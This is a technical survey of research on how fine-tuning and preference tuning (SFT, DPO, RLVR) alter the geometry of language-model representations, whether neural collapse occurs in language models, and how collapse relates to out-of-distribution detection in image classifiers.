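The explanation predicts a difference between DPO and RLHF, which uses the contrastive loss only to train the reward model. If the form of the loss causes the spreading, the reward model's representations should spread out, but the language model's may not. Li and colleagues did not test RLHF, so their result supports a claim about DPO, not about preference tuning in general.

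### The opposite result for RLVR

RLVR lowered the rank steadily, and Li and colleagues looked for an accompanying change in behaviour on AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems. They used pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. With $N=512$ samples per problem, of which $c$ are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

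After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model did better than the DPO checkpoint at pass@16 but worse at pass@256.

Losing rare solutions lowers pass@256 more than pass@16, while becoming more reliable on problems the model already solves mainly raises pass@16. A problem that the model solves in only 2 of its 512 attempts has a pass@16 of about 6% and a pass@256 of about 75%. If training removes those two solutions, both fall to zero, a much larger drop for pass@256. If training instead raises the model's success rate on another problem from a tenth to a half, pass@16 rises from about 82% to nearly 100%, while pass@256 barely changes because it was already near 100%. The result is therefore consistent with a model that has become more reliable on problems within its reach but has lost some unusual solutions.

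Li and colleagues suggest that a higher effective rank helps the model search for solutions, though they describe their findings as primarily correlational. But reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that already succeed, which could make the model's answers less varied regardless of the geometry.

The contrast between DPO and RLVR also has several possible causes, because RLVR came last in the sequence, used problems with checkable answers, and trained the model on its own attempts. To separate the objective from the data, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, trained small four-layer transformers on artificial tasks. Their methods included DPO and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of responses and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The two methods produced nearly the same result when the preference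 pairs came from the same reward that GRPO used and GRPO had a penalty of ordinary strength for moving away from the reference model. Both kept information that the reward ignored, but reduced that information's share of the variance to less than a fifth of the original.

These networks are tiny, but the experiment shows that a pairwise loss need not reshape a model differently from reinforcement learning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, place the main divide between SFT and reward optimization. They tracked the directions associated with two faults, repetition and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). SFT moved those directions substantially, while reward optimization mostly left them in place and changed how the model used them. They measured the position of a subspace, so their results are compatible with either a rise or a fall in rank.

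### Whether the expansion harms robustness

Li and colleagues' abstract states that SFT and DPO improve performance on data like the training set while "degrading out-of-distribution robustness". They suspect that the dimensions that expansion adds store details of the training examples, as the expansion during pretraining stored short phrases. If so, the model would become less robust as its representations spread out, and the third link of the collapse account could hold even though the first is backwards.

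Their experiment does not establish this for DPO, because the models never learned from comparisons between responses. They took checkpoints from different points in OLMo-2-1B's pretraining and used SFT to train each one to imitate the preferred responses in Anthropic-HH, a collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Checkpoints with more pretraining reached a lower loss on similar Anthropic-HH conversations, but their loss on conversations from another dataset, AlpacaFarm, levelled off or rose slightly.

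Li and colleagues also fine-tuned each checkpoint on AlpacaFarm and had a language model compare the result with the Anthropic-HH version. The Anthropic-HH version won 14% of comparisons when the base model had less pretraining and 9% when it had more. The base model's effective rank rose over the same checkpoints. They conclude that a base model with a higher rank is more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data.

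Both comparisons vary how long the base model was pretrained, and every model in them has been through SFT, so neither can show that SFT reduced robustness. The higher rank could also be incidental, since longer pretraining changes many other things. The win rate may instead reflect the choice of prompts, which came from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that AlpacaFarm training suits well. A longer-pretrained model might simply benefit more from suitable data, in which case the Anthropic-HH version would win less often without having become worse. Its quality does seem to have held up, since Anthropic-HH versions made from the later checkpoints won nearly half of their comparisons with the one made from the final checkpoint.

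Even if the result were reliable, it would concern OOD generalisation rather than awareness of unfamiliar inputs. A model can have a higher loss on AlpacaFarm even when its hidden states perfectly separate AlpacaFarm conversations from Anthropic-HH ones. Li and colleagues did not fit a detector or ask the models to express doubt.

### Other measurements of rank

Studies of other models have found that effective rank falls, but none tracks it through a DPO stage and reports the values. Liu and colleagues found that it fell under SFT, the reverse of the Tülu result. Li, Zheng and colleagues compared three Qwen base models with their post-trained releases, and separately ran GRPO on two Qwen base models. *SLPO* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models that reason in vectors instead of written tokens.

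| Work | Training | Hidden states measured | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | SFT, then DPO | Last token of web passages, final layer | Rises in both stages |
| Li and colleagues | RLVR after DPO | The same | Falls |
| Liu and colleagues | General SFT | Tokens of fixed prompts and responses | Falls from 0.74 to 0.71 of the dimension |
| Li, Zheng and colleagues | All post-training stages together | Artificial sequences, later half of the layers | Falls by 12 to 19% |
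| Li, Zheng and colleagues | GRPO | Artificial sequences | Falls in every run |
| *SLPO* | Reinforcement learning on final answers | Successive reasoning steps in one attempt | Falls in every setting |

Results are most consistent for reinforcement learning for correct answers, with all three works that examined it reporting a fall. However, *SLPO* measured how many directions a single chain of reasoning uses, while the others measured how far apart different inputs spread. In the models *SLPO* studied, consecutive steps moved further apart even though the whole chain used fewer directions.

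The evidence on SFT conflicts. Liu and colleagues mostly trained small models with LoRA and measured them on text resembling the training data, while Li and colleagues used a larger model and ordinary web text. Either difference could explain the conflict. The Qwen comparison can't settle DPO's effect, because a fall across all of post-training could hide a rise in one stage. None of the works in the table measures a language model before and after RLHF with a learned reward model.

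Studies of weight matrices report a different result. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) compared the singular values of each model's weight matrices before and after each of 29 post-training steps, covering SFT, DPO and several kinds of reinforcement learning. The cosine similarity was always above 0.9999. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) also reports a stable spectrum after RLVR, but a pronounced drift after SFT.

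Hidden states can change a lot even when the weight spectrum stays stable. Suppose a layer's inputs have a variance of 9 along one direction and 1 along another, and the layer multiplies the first direction by 3 and the second by 1. The output variances are 81 and 1, and the effective rank is about 1.07. If training swaps the two multipliers, the output variances become 9 and 9 and the effective rank rises to 2, but the matrix still has singular values of 3 and 1. Qi and colleagues found changes of roughly this kind. When they removed the part of the update that rescales the original directions and kept the part that recombines them or adds new ones, performance on mathematics stayed within 4.3 points of the full model in 24 of 25 cases.

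### Rank and the information a model keeps

Neither a rise nor a fall in effective rank establishes whether a model still distinguishes unfamiliar inputs. Li, Zheng and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Multiplying every hidden state by an invertible matrix $G$ and undoing the multiplication in the next layer leaves the network's function unchanged. But it changes the covariance from $\Sigma$ to $G\Sigma G^\top$, which can have almost any spectrum of the same ordinary rank.

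The same algebra applies to the Mahalanobis distance, provided that the detector's mean and covariance are estimated again after the change:

$$(Gh-G\mu)^\top(G\Sigma G^\top)^{-1}(Gh-G\mu)=(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu).$$

If the estimates are accurate, effective rank could therefore double or halve without changing the detection scores. Scores from detectors that use ordinary distance could change.

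Measurements on trained models also show that rank can fall with little change in the information a probe can recover. The models in the three Qwen pairs read sequences from an artificial process with hidden states, and a linear probe (a simple readout fitted to the activations) estimated the probability of each hidden state. Effective rank fell by 12 to 19%, but the probe's best $R^2$, its share of variance explained, changed by at most 0.05.

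*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used a probe on OLMo-2-7B's representations to recover information given earlier in the context. The probe's accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after SFT, then stayed roughly level through DPO and RLVR. If DPO expanded this model's representations as it did Tülu's, the expansion had little effect on the probe's accuracy. The study compared released checkpoints, so it does not isolate the effect of each training objective, and it did not test recognition of unfamiliar inputs.

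Rank can still matter in practice. In the small transformers, a new readout took longer to learn a variable when that variable accounted for less of the variance. On the original network, the readout came close to its best performance within 154 to 244 steps. After SFT, it did not get that close within 2,000 steps, even though most of the information was still there. A monitor trained on only a few examples might have the same problem.

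### How late layers could contract while effective rank rises

Das and colleagues reported a contraction in the late layers of aligned models, which appears to contradict the Tülu result. But the formula they printed would make their result an expansion, so the two results may not conflict. Even if they did measure a contraction, both results could be correct.

Das and colleagues added up changes over the last ten layers, while Li and colleagues looked only at the last one, so a rise in the last layer could coexist with a fall in the layers just below it. Whether late layers appear to contract also depends on what is measured. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) tracks eight Qwen and OLMo models from layer to layer. In the last phase of processing, the effective rank of the hidden states stayed about constant, while the effective rank of the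 updates (what each layer adds to the hidden state) fell in seven of the eight models.

The studies also used different texts. Das and colleagues used prompts from preference data, while the other study used web passages, which are less like what a model sees in alignment training. Preference tuning might draw conversational prompts together and spread web passages out, and each study would then have found half of the change. That would weaken the collapse account, because the less familiar text would be what spread out. Feature collapse would still be possible, however, since web passages could spread out among themselves and still overlap with conversations.

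Token position could have a similar effect. A web passage can end on almost any word, and its final hidden state reflects what might come next. Prompts in a chat format often end with the same marker, which opens the assistant's turn. A tuned model may then start its reply with one of a few standard openings, and that alone could make the hidden states more alike.

Finally, the two studies measured different parts of the spectrum. Effective rank uses every eigenvalue, whereas Das and colleagues fitted their curve only to the tail. Suppose that four directions hold these shares of the variance before and after tuning:

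| | Shares of variance | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 2.56 | 1.92 |
| After | 0.45, 0.45, 0.09, 0.01 | 2.67 | 2.42 |

Both summary measures rise because two directions now share the variance that one used to dominate. A fit to the tail would leave out the largest direction. The remaining shares were equal before tuning, but afterwards they are 0.45, 0.09 and 0.01, a steep decline that looks like contraction. The smallest direction has lost nine tenths of its share. If that direction separated unprecedented requests from routine ones, tuning could have moved the two closer together while raising the model's effective rank.

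## The case that language models do not undergo neural collapse

A change in effective rank does not test the second link of the collapse account. If the classes are next tokens, a collapsed model would give one hidden state to every context followed by "the", another to every context followed by "dog", and so on. Pretrained models are far from this, since most of the variance in their hidden states is among contexts with the same next token. There are good reasons to expect this. But the measurements all come from base models and define classes by next token, which is not the only possible choice.

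### Conditions that next-token prediction breaks

The means of $K$ classes can form a simplex only in a space with at least $K-1$ dimensions. Wu and Papyan trained models with hidden states of 64 to 1,024 dimensions on text with 29,233 distinct tokens, so the class means could not form a simplex. Such a model can come closest by spreading the class means evenly over a sphere.

Token frequencies are also very uneven. In TinyStories, the collection of machine-written children's stories that Wu and Papyan used, a token occurs about 16,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000. When classes are this unequal, a regular simplex no longer minimises the loss.

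Complete collapse onto separate class means is also impossible if even one context has two continuations. More than half of the sequences in TinyStories open with "Once upon a time", and about three quarters of those continue with a comma. The model computes the same hidden state for this opening every time, so that state is an example of both the comma class and at least one other class. If both classes had shrunk to a point, it would have to be the same point, and their means would be identical.

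Ambiguity also keeps the loss above zero. Even if every sequence without the comma continued with the same token, no model could average a loss below about 0.56 nats on this prediction. Language models usually train for at most a few passes over their data, and stop far short of the zero training error after which image classifiers collapse.

### How far small models went

In 2024, Wu and Papyan trained 230 language models with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They varied the width, depth, number of passes over the data and strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), then measured each property of neural collapse at the last layer.

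Variation within classes fell as models became wider and trained for longer. The class means spread more evenly over the sphere, but the angles between them became less equal with scale, moving them away from a simplex. The weight vectors did not line up with the class means. Their average cosine similarity was at most about 0.4, where full alignment would give 1. However, larger models' predictions matched the nearest-mean rule more often.

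The fall in within-class variation is less certain than it looks, because of how they measured it. The standard measure for two tokens $c$ and $c'$ compares the variance around each mean with the distance between the means:

$$\frac{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_{c'}^2}{2\,\lVert\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\rVert^2}$$

Wu and Papyan divided by the squared distance a second time, to give more weight to pairs of tokens that are hard to separate. Their measure therefore depends on the scale of the hidden states. Doubling every hidden state leaves the standard measure unchanged but divides theirs by four, although the clustering is the same.

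*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. An earlier version of the paper used the same variant and reported that within-category variation improved 145-fold with model size. A factor of 64 came from the largest model having eight times as many dimensions as the smallest. Under the standard measure, the trend was flat or slightly reversed. Wu and Papyan report that their class means moved further from the centre as models grew wider, so part of the fall they found may have the same cause.

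They also tested whether collapse is associated with better prediction among models of the same size. They trained 21 copies of one small model that differed only in the order of the training data. Five of their seven measures correlated significantly with loss on held-out stories. The nearest-mean rule had the strongest correlation, with an $R^2$ of 0.49. Within-class variation had an $R^2$ of only 0.19 and a p-value of 0.0485, which would not be significant after correcting for testing seven measures. These results give no sign that partial collapse is harmful, but the held-out stories closely resembled the training data.

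### Why a mean cosine is not evidence of a simplex

Abrahao shows that the average cosine over all pairs of class means is nearly fixed in advance, so a value near the simplex's $-1/(K-1)$ is little evidence of neural collapse.

Let $\tilde v_1,\dots,\tilde v_K$ be the class means after subtracting their average, so that they sum to zero. The squared length of the sum is then also zero:

$$0=\Big\lVert\sum_k \tilde v_k\Big\rVert^2=\sum_k\lVert\tilde v_k\rVert^2+\sum_{j\neq k}\tilde v_j\cdot\tilde v_k$$

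If every vector has length $r$, the first sum is $Kr^2$. The second has $K(K-1)$ terms, each equal to $r^2$ times a cosine, so the mean cosine is $-1/(K-1)$ however the vectors are arranged.

For example, four centred means could lie on a line, two at $+1$ and two at $-1$. Two of the six pairs have a cosine of 1 and four have a cosine of $-1$, so the average is $-1/3$. This is the same as the average for a four-class simplex, even though the means coincide in pairs and span one dimension instead of three.

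Abrahao's earlier version made the same mistake. It reported a mean cosine of about $-0.10$ for ten categories, close to the ideal $-0.111$, as evidence of a simplex, but random groupings of the same tokens score as well or better. A valid test has to measure how much the cosines vary from pair to pair. The original result for image classifiers still holds because the cosine of every pair approached the ideal value.

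Abrahao describes another mistake that matters for the third link. A detector based on distances to category means seemed to recognise unfamiliar documents well, with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.97. But it computed distances for only about 500 common tokens and gave all others a fixed fallback value, and the unfamiliar documents contained more of these other tokens. When Abrahao scored only the tokens with a computed distance, the AUROC fell to between 0.36 and 0.45, which is worse than guessing, so the detector had been picking up rare vocabulary rather than geometry.

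### Where the variance lies

To avoid these problems, Abrahao measured shares of variance, which don't depend on scale. The 14 base models come from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families and have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model read Wikipedia text, and Abrahao sorted the hidden states at the layer before the last by the token that actually came next. A clustering algorithm then grouped tokens with similar means into ten categories. The total variance splits exactly into three parts:

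$$\underbrace{\sum_c n_c\,\sigma_c^2}_{\text{context within a token}}+\underbrace{\sum_c n_c\,\lVert\mu_c-m_{k(c)}\rVert^2}_{\text{token identity within a category}}+\underbrace{\sum_k N_k\,\lVert m_k-\mu_G\rVert^2}_{\text{category}}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of hidden states followed by token $c$, and $\sigma_c^2$ is their variance around the token's mean $\mu_c$. Category $k$ has $N_k$ hidden states with mean $m_k$, $k(c)$ is the category of token $c$, and $\mu_G$ is the overall mean. In a fully collapsed model, the context part would be zero.

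| Model | Context within a token | Token identity | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

In 13 of the 14 models, context within a token accounts for 79 to 91% of the variance, category for 4 to 12%, and token identity for 4 to 13%. The exception is GPT-2 XL, whose category means lie almost on a single line. The shares show no consistent trend with model size, and they barely changed when Abrahao raised the number of tokens covered from about 500 to about 25,000.

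Models also do not move steadily closer to collapse as training continues. In Pythia, the category share peaked at 15 to 21% within the first thousand training steps and then fell to about 6%. In four of the six sizes measured, it later rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. OLMo-2-1B followed a similar path, from 20% after about a billion tokens to 8% after 21 billion and 11% after four trillion. Its within-token share dipped to 73% when the category share peaked and later returned to about 80%. In an image classifier, the equivalent share would fall towards zero during the terminal phase of training.

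We would expect a large within-token share of the variance because the next token is often ambiguous. When "the" comes next, "a", "his" or a full stop might have been almost as likely, and the hidden state has to encode the probabilities of all of them. The split shows that hidden states with the same next token are widely scattered. But variance doesn't measure useful information, and a few dimensions with very large values can dominate it, so the model may not need all of that scatter.

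### The information floor

Abrahao also proves that some spread is unavoidable. Take a category of two tokens, "he" and "she", and let $q(h)$ be the model's probability of "he" at hidden state $h$, given that the next token is one of the two. Let $\bar q$ be its average over contexts. The conditional information $I$ measures how much the context affects the choice between the two words:

$$I = H(\bar q)-\mathbb{E}\,[H(q(h))]$$

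where $H$ is entropy. If the model gives the same odds in every context, $I$ is zero. If "he" and "she" are equally common and the context always settles which one comes next, $I$ is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats.

Let $D$ be the mean squared distance of the category's hidden states from their average, and let $u = w_{\text{he}}-w_{\text{she}}$ be the difference between the two weight vectors, with length at most $R$. The floor is

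$$D\;\ge\;\frac{16\,\bar q(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\,I.$$

The proof has three steps:

1. Conditional information limits how little $q$ can vary. The divergence of $q$ from $\bar q$ is at most $(q-\bar q)^2/\big(\bar q(1-\bar q)\big)$, so averaging gives $\operatorname{Var}(q)\ge\bar q(1-\bar q)\,I$.
2. Up to a constant, $u\cdot h$ is the log-odds of "he" against "she". The sigmoid function that turns log-odds into probabilities never has a slope above $1/4$, so $\operatorname{Var}(u\cdot h)\ge 16\operatorname{Var}(q)$.
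3. The variance of $u\cdot h$ is at most $R^2D$, since $u$ has length at most $R$.

Suppose the model gives "he" a probability of 0.9 in half of the contexts and 0.1 in the other half. Then $I$ is about 0.37 nats, so the log-odds must have a variance of at least 1.47. The actual variance is about 4.8.

The bound is much looser in trained models than in this example. Abrahao checked 286 pairs of tokens in four models, and the median variance of the log-odds was 21 times the bound. For categories with more than two tokens, the bound is a conjecture. Abrahao expects its constant to be ten thousand to a hundred thousand times weaker for a category of about 500 tokens, which would make the bound too weak for quantitative use.

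The floor also rules out less than the title *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* suggests. $D$ is the spread of the whole category, so a model could satisfy the floor by placing every "he" context at one point and every "she" context at another, which is neural collapse with tokens as the classes. The floor excludes merging the two points in a model that still chooses between the words by context. Ambiguity, not the floor, is the obstacle to token-level collapse. The floor also does not set a minimum share of variance, because longer weight vectors can produce the same predictions from a smaller spread.

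Abrahao then tested whether categories with more conditional information are more spread out. Total variance within a category showed no consistent relationship with conditional information, but identity dispersion, the spread of the token means within a category, correlated positively with it in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of grouping tokens. Across 157 categories, the partial correlation was 0.755 after controlling for the category's frequency, its number of tokens and the entropy of its token frequencies. One model's conditional information also predicted another model's dispersion, with a median rank correlation of 0.76 over twelve ordered pairs of models, so the result is not specific to one model's geometry.

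However, some correlation of this kind is hard to avoid. If context did not affect the choice between "he" and "she", the contexts before each word would come from the same pool, and their mean representations would be the same apart from noise. The more the contexts differ, the further apart those means can be. The result fits the idea that models use this variance to store information about context, but many other ways of representing context would also produce it.

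### Unique contexts and other choices of class

The argument from ambiguity does not account for long contexts. "Once upon a time" recurs constantly, but a thousand-token context almost certainly appears only once in the training data, with a single continuation. A large enough model could in principle memorise that continuation and drive the loss on it to zero.

In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on artificial languages in which every context is unique. In the simplest language, each of the 800 inputs consists of an identifying number, a shade of colour and a variety of shape, and the answer is one of eight colour-shape combinations, such as "red circle". After 30 passes over the data, inputs that shared a colour or a shape had similar hidden states, though nothing in the labels connects a red circle with a red square.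 After 10,000 passes, the larger models had moved close to neural collapse, and most of that similarity had gone. In two more complex languages, traces of it remained.

Transformers can approach neural collapse with few classes, enough capacity and thousands of passes over the data. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis note that ordinary pretraining, which rarely repeats its data, may behave differently. In the Pythia and OLMo-2 checkpoints, category structure partly returned late in training, which suggests that pretraining does behave differently. Developers can reuse preference datasets, which are much smaller than pretraining corpora, but they normally make only a few passes over them.

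Sorting contexts by the token that actually came next could also miss a different kind of collapse. In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) found that if a sufficiently flexible model reached the lowest possible loss, its hidden states for contexts with the same set of possible next tokens would point in the same direction, even when the probabilities differ. If only "he" or "she" can follow two contexts, their hidden states align even if the odds are 90 to 10 in one and 50 to 50 in the other. A smaller component of each hidden state preserves the odds.

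They confirmed the pattern in a four-layer transformer trained on simplified stories with 104 distinct tokens. The theory assumes that a model has at least as many dimensions as tokens, which isn't true of large language models. But if a model did collapse this way, its within-token variance could still be large, because a token like "the" follows contexts with many different sets of possible continuations. Abrahao's split is therefore strong evidence against collapse by next token, but little evidence for or against collapse by set of continuations.

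The case against neural collapse applies even less to whole prompts. With two classes, such as requests to answer and requests to refuse, most of the obstacles to collapse in next-token prediction disappear, because there are more than enough dimensions, the developer can balance the examples, and most prompts clearly belong to one class. This does not show whether the preference loss favours such a collapse.

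### What preference tuning could change

No published work appears to apply Abrahao's variance split to a model before and after preference tuning. Abrahao lists instruction-tuned models as still to be measured, and Wu and Papyan left out SFT, RLHF and DPO. The comparison could be made with Tülu 3's separate checkpoints, using the same text and token categories for each stage.

Until someone makes it, we can only infer the effect of preference tuning from the floor. If preference tuning makes the choice of token within a category depend less on context, the floor falls. The hidden states can then move closer together, but they do not have to. The variance Abrahao measured was already far above the floor, so lowering the floor might have no effect.

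Tuning could lower the floor. Suppose that before tuning, the model opens its reply with "Sure" or "Certainly", and gives "Certainly" a probability of 0.7 for half of the prompts and 0.3 for the others. The conditional information is about 0.08 nats. If tuning raises the probability of "Certainly" to 0.95 for every prompt, the conditional information and the floor both drop to zero.

Now suppose the words are "Sure" and "Sorry", with the same starting probabilities. Safety training might give "Sorry" a probability of 0.95 for harmful prompts and 0.05 for harmless ones. The conditional information then rises to about 0.49 nats, and the floor rises sixfold. In both examples, the average entropy for a given prompt falls from 0.61 to 0.20 nats.

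Studies of outputs therefore can't show whether the floor rises or falls. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) compares base and aligned Llama-2 and Llama-3 models by their branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens. It reports that alignment narrows the range of continuations. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracks the loss of variety through each stage. Models trained for long reasoning lost most of their variety at SFT, while ordinary instruction-following models lost it mainly at DPO. On three mathematics and coding tasks, DPO made the reasoning models' answers slightly more varied. These results describe how much the answers to one prompt vary, whereas the floor depends on how much the model's choices differ from one prompt to another.

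## The case that neural collapse helps detection

Even if preference tuning did cause neural collapse, unfamiliar inputs would not necessarily become harder to detect. In image classifiers, where neural collapse is well established, several studies have found that networks with tight, well-separated classes are often better at detecting new kinds of images. But some changes that tighten the classes make detection worse, and the benefit may not carry over to language models.

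### Speeding up collapse

*Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) changed an ordinary image classifier only by dividing each image's last-layer vector by its length before classification. All vectors then lie on a sphere, so the classes can differ only in direction. With this change, the properties of neural collapse appeared up to five times sooner.

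The researchers trained 15 copies of each network on the animal and vehicle photographs that Lee and colleagues used, and tested them on the same house numbers. The detector fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class and flagged images in regions of low density. After 60 passes over the training data, the smaller of the two networks had a higher average AUROC than the unmodified version had after 350. The worst copy's AUROC rose by 4.7 points.

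Dividing by length might help detection for reasons unrelated to collapse, so the researchers also tested the effect of collapse directly. They took 15 unmodified networks after 50 passes and continued training each one in two ways. One version kept the usual classification loss, and the other minimised only measures of the network's distance from neural collapse. After two more passes, AUROC had risen by an average of 3.8 points in the networks trained on the collapse measures and 0.8 points in those trained on the classification loss. The average gain with the classification loss never exceeded 1.7 points in 20 passes.

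This is good evidence that moving towards collapse can improve detection, but the improvement didn't last. Nearly all the networks in the second group were past their best after seven passes. In ordinary training, too, collapse and AUROC rose together at first but were uncorrelated after pass 150. All the networks in this second experiment had limits on how far each layer could stretch distances, which are meant to prevent feature collapse. Collapse might be less helpful in a network without those limits.

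Collapse can also remove a useful signal. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023) point out in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* that it pushes all vectors towards the same length, although length can indicate how familiar an image is. They divide each vector by its length during training but use the original length as the detection score. Dividing by length makes the training gradient perpendicular to the vector, so each update makes the vector slightly longer. For example, a step of 1 at right angles to a vector of length 10 gives a length of about 10.05. Haas and colleagues argue that images with common features receive more of these updates and end up with longer vectors.

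Length alone then gave an AUROC of 97.4% on the house numbers and 88.7% on photographs of other everyday objects. The benefit came from keeping length out of the collapse, and Haas and colleagues say their method doesn't need neural collapse to work. Regmi (2024), in *T2FNorm*, also warns that adding division by length to a network does not guarantee a substantial improvement in detection.

### Unfamiliar images at right angles to the classes

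In *NECO*, Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023) offer a geometric explanation for why collapse might help detection. They found that as training continued, the average vector of unfamiliar images became nearly perpendicular to the class means. If individual unfamiliar images behave the same way, they lie mostly outside the small subspace that the familiar classes occupy.

Their score measures how much of a vector lies inside that subspace:

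$$\text{NECO}(x)=\frac{\lVert P\,h(x)\rVert}{\lVert h(x)\rVert}$$

Here $P$ projects the vector onto the first $d$ principal components of the familiar data, the directions in which that data varies most. If the only such direction is the horizontal axis, a vector at $(10,1)$ scores about 0.995 and one at $(3,4)$ scores 0.6. A low score marks an image as unfamiliar.

Ben Ammar and colleagues tested the NECO score on a vision transformer fine-tuned to recognise the thousand categories of ImageNet. For transformers, they multiply the score by the classifier's largest output score. Averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images, this product had an AUROC of 94.1% and a false positive rate of 27.5% at 95% recall, compared with 93.1% and 31.0% for the Mahalanobis distance. The largest output score alone had 93.0% and 33.1%, so the geometry added about one point of AUROC and removed about a sixth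 of the false positives.

NECO did worse with a small convolutional network trained on 100 categories of everyday objects and tested on the animal and vehicle photographs. Its AUROC was 70.3%, compared with 75.4% for the classifier's highest class probability, the simplest score.

The theory also covers only the *average* unfamiliar vector. Ben Ammar and colleagues prove that this average scores zero under their assumptions, and they note that individual images need not. For example, if two classes have means at $(10,0)$ and $(-10,0)$, and two unfamiliar images land at $(10,1)$ and $(-10,1)$, the average of the two images is $(0,1)$, which is perpendicular to both class means and scores zero. But each image lies one unit from a class mean and scores 0.995.

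### Closeness to the weight vectors

In a fully collapsed classifier, every training image's vector, measured from the overall mean $\mu_G$, points in the same direction as the weight vector of its class. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, reason that unfamiliar images should line up less well, because training never pushed them towards any weight vector. They also expect familiar vectors to be longer, since the classes need room to spread into a simplex. Their score combines both ideas:

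$$s(x)=\lVert w_c\rVert\cos\big(w_c,\;h(x)-\mu_G\big)+\alpha\lVert h(x)\rVert_1$$

Here $c$ is the class that the network predicts, $w_c$ is its weight vector, and $\lVert h\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates of $h$. The number $\alpha$ sets how much this length counts.

The table gives the average AUROC for two networks, one trained on the ten categories of animals and vehicles and one on ImageNet. The nearest-neighbour detector measures an input's distance to stored training examples, and Scale adjusts the network's activations before computing a score from its outputs.

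| Detector | Ten categories | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 89.8% | 81.6% |
| NECO | 90.0% | 85.9% |
| Closeness to weight vector | 90.5% | 84.4% |
| Closeness plus length | 90.5% | 88.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 92.2% | 82.6% |
| Scale | 86.0% | 90.3% |

Liu and Qin's full score had the best average over the two networks, although another detector beat it on each one. Length made a large difference in the ImageNet network, where familiar images clustered less tightly, but none in the ten-category network.

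Neither network had fully collapsed, so a detector can use this geometry well before collapse is complete. But the comparison changes the detector and not the network, so it can't establish whether more collapse would make detection easier.

### Strengthening and weakening collapse in the same network

In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) changed the amount of collapse directly. They divided each network into an encoder, which turns an image into a vector, and a two-layer projector, which transforms that vector before it reaches the classifier. They tried to prevent collapse in the encoder and force it in the projector.

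To force it, they fixed the projector's weights in the shape of a simplex and never trained them. For a layer of width $D$, the basic matrix is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{D}{D-1}}\Big(I-\tfrac{1}{D}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\Big),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. Its columns are unit vectors with equal angles between them. For $D=3$, they are 120 degrees apart. The network also divides the projector's output by its length, as in the 2022 experiments.

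To prevent collapse in the encoder, Harun and colleagues added a penalty to the loss. For a batch of $N$ images with encoder vectors $\bar z_n$, scaled to length 1, the penalty is

$$-\frac1N\sum_{n}\log\min_{i\neq n}\lVert\bar z_n-\bar z_i\rVert.$$

This is entropy regularisation, because the distance to the nearest neighbour estimates how spread out a distribution is. If two vectors nearly coincide, the logarithm of their distance is a large negative number and the penalty is high. Halving every nearest-neighbour distance raises the penalty by about 0.69. Training with this penalty therefore tends to keep images of the same class apart.

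They trained five networks on 100 ImageNet categories and measured collapse by

$$\text{NC1}=\frac1K\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within classes, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance between the $K$ class means, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. A lower value means tighter classes relative to the distances between them.

The detector used the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the classifier's output scores. To test generalisation, Harun and colleagues froze the network and trained a new classifier on its vectors to recognise the categories of an unfamiliar dataset. That classifier's error is the transfer error. Both results below are averages over eight unfamiliar datasets, and lower is better.

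| Network and layer | NC1 | False positive rate | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17, encoder | 2.18 | 87.6% | 41.9% |
| VGG17, projector | 0.39 | 65.1% | 66.4% |
| ResNet18, encoder | 1.76 | 86.2% | 47.7% |
| ResNet18, projector | 0.34 | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| ViT-Tiny, encoder | 5.77 | 90.9% | 52.6% |
| ViT-Tiny, projector | 2.75 | 83.2% | 63.5% |

In every network, the more collapsed layer was better for detection and worse for generalisation. Across the layers of VGG17, stronger collapse also correlated with better detection (0.77) and worse generalisation (−0.60).

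The trade-off makes sense because the two tasks need different information. Suppose a network has learned to put all flowers in one class. Collapse discards the differences between roses and daisies, which a new classifier would need to tell them apart. A detector that only has to distinguish flowers from aircraft doesn't need those differences, and they may even make its task harder.

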